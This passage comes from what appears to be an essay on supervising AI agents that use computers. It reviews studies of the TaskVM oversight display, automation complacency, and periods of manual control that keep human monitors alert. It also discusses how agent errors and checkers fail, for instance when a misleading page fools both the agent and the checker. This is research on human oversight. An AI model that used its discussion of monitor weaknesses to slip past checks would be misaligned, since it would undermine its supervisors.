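Yang and colleagues also had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface. On a seven-point scale, people's average trust was 4.36 with chat and 5.54 with TaskVM, and their sense of being able to stop, redirect and correct the agent was 4.63 with chat and 5.56 with TaskVM. Both interfaces replayed recorded runs with the same agent behaviour and errors, so the extra trust must have come from the display.

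The researchers didn't directly measure whether people detected more of the agent's errors. The nearest measure was a set of questions about what had changed and which goals and limits applied. People answered 84.8% of them correctly with TaskVM and 73.3% with chat, but only eight people had results for both. Three did better with TaskVM, two did better with chat and three did equally well, so the results don't reliably show an improvement.

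Another measure was whether people made the right correction when the task required one. By the end of the task, 18 had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface had been unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Something other than the interface, perhaps which task people got with it, seems to have determined the result, so this measure can't show whether TaskVM helps people notice errors.

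Checking the screen also has limits. Yang and colleagues note that a booking page can show a new date without proving that the airline has processed a refund. A page can mislead the checker as well as the agent. When Yin and colleagues tested browser agents that read pages as text, misleading signs of success accounted for 34% to 77% of failures, depending on the agent. TaskVM's checker is separate from its agent, but both ran on the same model in these tests, so they might make the same mistake.

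The train booking would be a hard case for TaskVM. The user would probably list two tickets, Edinburgh and Friday as the values they want, and might protect their saved card details. A booking with insurance would still meet all of those conditions. The display would help only if the observations it showed included the insurance and the user read that line.

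## Intermittent manual control

With intermittent manual control, the user occasionally does some of the agent's work by hand, rather than only reviewing it through confirmation steps and logs. They either complete a task themselves or take over part of a long job before returning it to the agent.

Taking manual control from time to time might help a supervisor in two ways. Within a session, it might restore their attention, which can lapse during a 40-minute spreadsheet job even if they know spreadsheets very well. Over months, it might preserve the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work. Someone who delegates one train booking a week has no long session in which to lose attention, but after a year or two they may have forgotten that railway websites have boxes ticked by default.

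### Ten minutes back at the gauges

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a remedy for the complacency that Parasuraman had demonstrated three years earlier. Participants again flew a simulated aircraft while trying to catch engine malfunctions that the software missed, this time over three 30-minute sessions.

In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, then handed it back to the software. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. A control group left the job to the software throughout. All three groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, the first two groups caught significantly more than the control group.

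The percentages come from a US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, which contains two papers on what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of the software's failures before the period of manual control. Afterwards, the two groups that could receive it caught about 62%. In the first ten minutes after it, they caught 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the control group.

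The advantage then shrank. With three sessions, the experiment ended 40 minutes after the period of manual control, so it can't show how much of the gain would have lasted an hour. The two papers disagree on some details, including the number of sessions, which one gives as four. A detection rate that began at 60% and then fell also couldn't have averaged 62%, so either the figures are rough or the advantage shrank partly because the control group improved.

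Experienced pilots showed a similar benefit, though they started from a higher level. In another experiment, people took the monitoring back twice, in the second and third sessions, and did better overall after these spells than before them. The researchers thought repeated spells might indefinitely keep monitoring from deteriorating, with more frequent spells where a higher standard was needed. Two spells in one experiment are weak evidence for an indefinite effect, but they suggest that the remedy can work more than once.

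A later experiment did not reproduce the benefit. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) had four groups monitor manually for a period halfway through and compared them with a fifth group that did not. They found no significant effect among the 60 participants. Mouloua worked on both experiments, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. The later experiment also compared two versions of the simulation and two kinds of screen, and only one group had no manual period, so it could have missed a modest effect, though it would probably have detected a gain of 30 percentage points.

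### What people practised

In these experiments, people took back the job of finding malfunctions for ten minutes, which gave them practice at the skill the researchers later measured.

They also probably had far more malfunctions to find. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version of the simulation with sixteen malfunctions every ten minutes, of which the software left two or seven for the participant. If the later experiments used similar numbers, people who took over the monitoring went from a few malfunctions to all sixteen. A correct response also immediately returned the gauge's pointer to the centre, so they could see that they had been right.

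A burst of faults might make people more ready to respond, just as Wolfe's searchers missed fewer tools when tools were common. Morrison's report gives no false-alarm rates, so we can't tell whether the period of manual control made people better at recognising malfunctions or only more willing to report them. A warning on the display that control of the task was about to switch may also have helped, by reminding people that the software could fail. In that case, a reminder alone might have worked about as well.

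The comparison in Morrison's report has the same problem. Both conditions involved monitoring, so it doesn't show what people notice while doing something else, such as buying a ticket. According to the report, people who weren't pilots detected over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the engine themselves, but only about 32% of those the software missed. For pilots, the figures were about 70% and 55%. In the "manual" condition, people watched the gauges without help and probably had more malfunctions to find.

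Booking a train by hand gives the user little practice at finding an agent's mistakes. They would get more relevant practice from looking for a few faults planted in the agent's logs and then being shown the ones they missed. In the coding experiment, people fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had turned out, though practice may also have helped.

An agent that returned work only to inattentive users would also need planted faults. In the flight simulation, the experimenters knew about every malfunction, so they could identify people whose detection rate fell below the 57% threshold. An agent that leaves an insurance box ticked by mistake has no such record of its own errors.

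### How often to switch

People can usually resume a task after a short break without doing it worse. In an experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992, 18 people alternated between manual and partly automated work in ten-minute blocks. They did each task about as well after the automation as before it, and no worse than six people who never used automation. This result is about how well people did the tasks, not how well they noticed the software's mistakes.

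The experiment included a rough test of supervision. The software occasionally did its job badly, for example by letting a target drift, and people later reported any lapses they had noticed. They reported 50% of the lapses in steering, 40% in monitoring the gauges, and 25% in managing fuel. Fuel management was the most complex of the three tasks and so the most like an agent's work. But the researchers didn't ask after every block, so people may have noticed some lapses and forgotten them before they were asked.

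Switching too often may be harmful. In one experiment in Morrison's report, people could hand the steering to the software for two minutes at a time, and they made three to ten switches per 20-minute session. Performance was worse in sessions with more switches, possibly because switching disrupted people's work or because those who were struggling asked for help more often. In a preliminary analysis, switches did less harm when the person chose when to switch than when the computer did.

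Users could decide when to take work back, but those who have become complacent may never do so. A fixed schedule avoids this problem but can interrupt at a bad time. A reasonable compromise might be for the agent to suggest a period of manual work at a natural break, such as the end of a worksheet, and let the user postpone it.

### Learning by controlling and learning by watching

A user can watch the agent closely and still not know what a mistake would look like. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested whether people learn to detect failures better by operating a system or by watching one. *The Internal Model*, their earlier conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, gives more detail.

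Participants either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally, the cursor abruptly began to respond differently to the controls, which made it harder to keep on target. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. The experiment lasted six days, with about six people in each group.

| Group | First three days | Last three days |
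|---|---|---|
| Controlled first | Used the joystick | Watched the autopilot |
| Watched first | Watched the autopilot | Used the joystick |
| Only watched | Watched the autopilot | Watched the autopilot |

People controlling the cursor detected the changes faster and more accurately than people watching it. The accuracy measure accounted for both hits and false alarms, so the people in control were better at telling failures from normal behaviour, not just more willing to report a failure.

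The advantage lasted after people stopped controlling. Those who had used the joystick for three days were better at monitoring the autopilot than people who began by watching it. People who had watched for three days were no better at watching in the next three. Watching first gave people at most a slight initial advantage with the joystick, and it was gone by the next day of testing.

This test measured error detection, and its result supports Bainbridge's view that monitors depend on skills they acquired by doing the work. The advantage of skilled programmers in the coding experiment also supports this view.

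The joystick users' advantage doesn't seem to have depended on feeling a failure in their hands, which matters here because nobody can feel a non-refundable fare. Kessel and Wickens initially thought that this feeling explained much of the advantage, but *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports that people did just as well with a joystick that offered no resistance. People who had switched to watching no longer had a joystick at all, so their advantage must have come from something else, probably a better idea of how the cursor moved when it was working properly.

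Gawron describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry that found the opposite result. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see outside, flying some aspects of the approach by hand and leaving others to the autopilot. They missed failures only in the aspects they were flying themselves, and they were also slower to detect failures there.

The engineer William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people notice failures if the work gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Landing an aircraft, or booking a train five minutes before a meeting, may leave too little attention. This is a reason not to schedule manual work for busy moments.

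The two results conflict less when read as advice about training. Ephrath and Curry's pilots could all fly by hand, so when they did well at watching the autopilot, they were using knowledge from years of manual flying. People may learn what a fault looks like by doing a job, and then spot faults more easily when they aren't busy doing it.

### What fades without practice

If people learn to supervise a task by doing it, they may lose that ability when they stop doing it. To investigate how this might be affecting airline pilots, Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014).

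According to Inside Science, pilots with the autopilot off flew by hand but still followed the computer's instructions. With the flight director off as well, they had to work out where to go from their instruments. With everything off, they had to remember where they were and where they should be going. The main measure, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, was the percentage of tasks in which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error, including large deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

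*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight and keep it up to date, and called this "flat-out intellectual work."

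The study is better evidence of which skills are weak than of how much skill pilots have lost. It tested only sixteen pilots and tested them once, with no measure of how well they flew before they relied on automation. It also tested their flying, not whether they notice an autopilot's mistakes. But a pilot who can't picture where the aircraft should be would presumably struggle to notice the autopilot taking it somewhere else.

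Clicking and typing are the computer user's equivalent of handling the aircraft. Users are unlikely to forget these skills and don't need them to supervise an agent. The equivalent of the pilot's mental picture is knowing roughly what a ticket costs, which choices the site offers and what the total usually includes. Someone who has lost this knowledge could read a receipt with $12 of insurance on it and see nothing unusual.

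Casner also suggested that whether pilots retain these mental skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation flies. That would help people who use agents, because staying engaged takes less effort than doing the task manually. For example, a user could guess the total before opening the receipt. If they expect $96 and see $108, they have a reason to look at the details.

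### Which tasks to do by hand

Manual work may help most before the user starts delegating. Controlling the system first made Kessel and Wickens's participants better at monitoring it, so someone who has never filed an expense claim should probably file one by hand before asking an agent to do it.

After that, manual work is most useful for tasks that involve choices the user can't see in the result. When someone buys tickets, starts a subscription or changes privacy settings, the page offers several options, but the confirmation shows at most the one the agent picked. Renaming 300 files by hand would teach the user almost nothing.

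The user may not have to do the whole task. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults on a ship using one of two systems. Both gave the same advice, but one required the students to enter the relevant readings and the other did everything automatically. Students took more wrong actions with the automatic system. When the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered readings approached problems in a more structured way.

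That experiment measured diagnosis, not whether people caught a system giving bad advice. Still, it suggests a way to divide up a train booking. The agent could find the trains and type the passengers' names, then leave the user to choose a fare and decide about each extra on the booking page itself. Unlike a confirmation step, which the user can get through by clicking "approve", this requires them to make a choice.

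For a long job, the user can do a sample by hand and compare it with the agent's version. This is much better at exposing a flawed method than an isolated mistake. Suppose an agent reconciles twelve months of accounts, and the user does one month themselves without looking at the agent's answer. If the agent ignored refunds in every month, the comparison is likely to reveal it, as long as the chosen month has refunds and the user handles them correctly. If the agent made a mistake in only one month, the user has a one in twelve chance of picking that month.

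### The cost in time

The cost of regular manual work is easy to calculate. If a task takes h minutes by hand and d minutes to delegate and check, doing one task in n by hand adds an average of

(h − d) / n minutes per task.

Suppose a booking takes ten minutes by hand and two minutes with an agent. A person who makes 50 bookings a year would save 400 minutes by delegating them all. If they did every tenth booking themselves, they would save 360 minutes. In general, someone who does one task in n by hand gives up 1/n of the time that delegation would save.

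It is harder to say whether those 40 minutes are well spent. Suppose, generously, that each manual booking raises the user's detection rate from 30% to 60% for the next nine bookings, about the size of the gain in the first ten minutes after the manual spell in the flight simulation. If one booking in 20 contains a fault that loses $30 unless the user catches it, the manual booking saves

9 × 1/20 × $30 × 0.3 = $4.05.

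Intermittent manual control takes eight extra minutes, which cost $4 to someone who values their time at $30 an hour. That is roughly what it saves them. If the agent were ten times as reliable, the saving would be about 40 cents.

Even this is too optimistic for weekly bookings. In the laboratory, the gain from manual control was shrinking within 40 minutes, but if a user books every tenth train by hand, the nine bookings in between take two months. Restoring attention justifies manual work during a long session, but not this kind of occasional booking.

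The argument from knowledge is stronger for regular errands because an agent may repeat the same mistake. If it leaves the insurance box ticked every week, a user who makes one booking by hand can discover the box, check old receipts and tell the agent to untick it in future. At $12 a policy, that would save $600 over the next 50 bookings. Finding mistakes in work they had already accepted can also give users a more realistic idea of how often the agent errs.

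The experiments show little about how often users should do the task by hand. The flight simulations and joystick tests lasted hours or days, and Casner and colleagues didn't compare different amounts of practice. It might be better for users to take over when the task changes, such as after a website redesign or when a new type of ticket appears, than at fixed intervals, because what they learned last year may no longer apply.

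A direct test with computer-using agents would need to run for months. One group would delegate every task, and the other would do every tenth task by hand. Researchers would plant the same faults in both groups' delegated work. They would also need to record false alarms and extra time, because people who had just seen a pre-ticked box might become suspicious of every receipt.

### Taking over when the agent gets stuck

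Users already do some manual work when an agent can't continue, for example at a captcha. If this counts as practice, regular users might not need scheduled periods of manual control.

Whether taking over helps a user notice the agent's mistakes depends on what they do once in control. Solving a captcha teaches them nothing about fares. Someone who finishes the booking themselves, as the "takeover" users in Guo and colleagues' recordings tended to do, learns more, because they see the payment page and have to deal with the insurance. But they may not see the fares the agent rejected on an earlier page. Endsley and Kiris found that people were slower to make decisions after an automatic system failed, so the user may also need time to work out what the agent has already done.

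Takeovers also give users no practice with the kind of mistake they are most likely to miss, because they happen when the agent detects a problem or the user notices one. An agent doesn't get stuck on a pre-ticked box, for example, so it doesn't ask the user to take over. As agents improve, they get stuck less often, so a user who relied on takeovers for practice would get less of it each year and have less experience to draw on when a rare mistake did occur.
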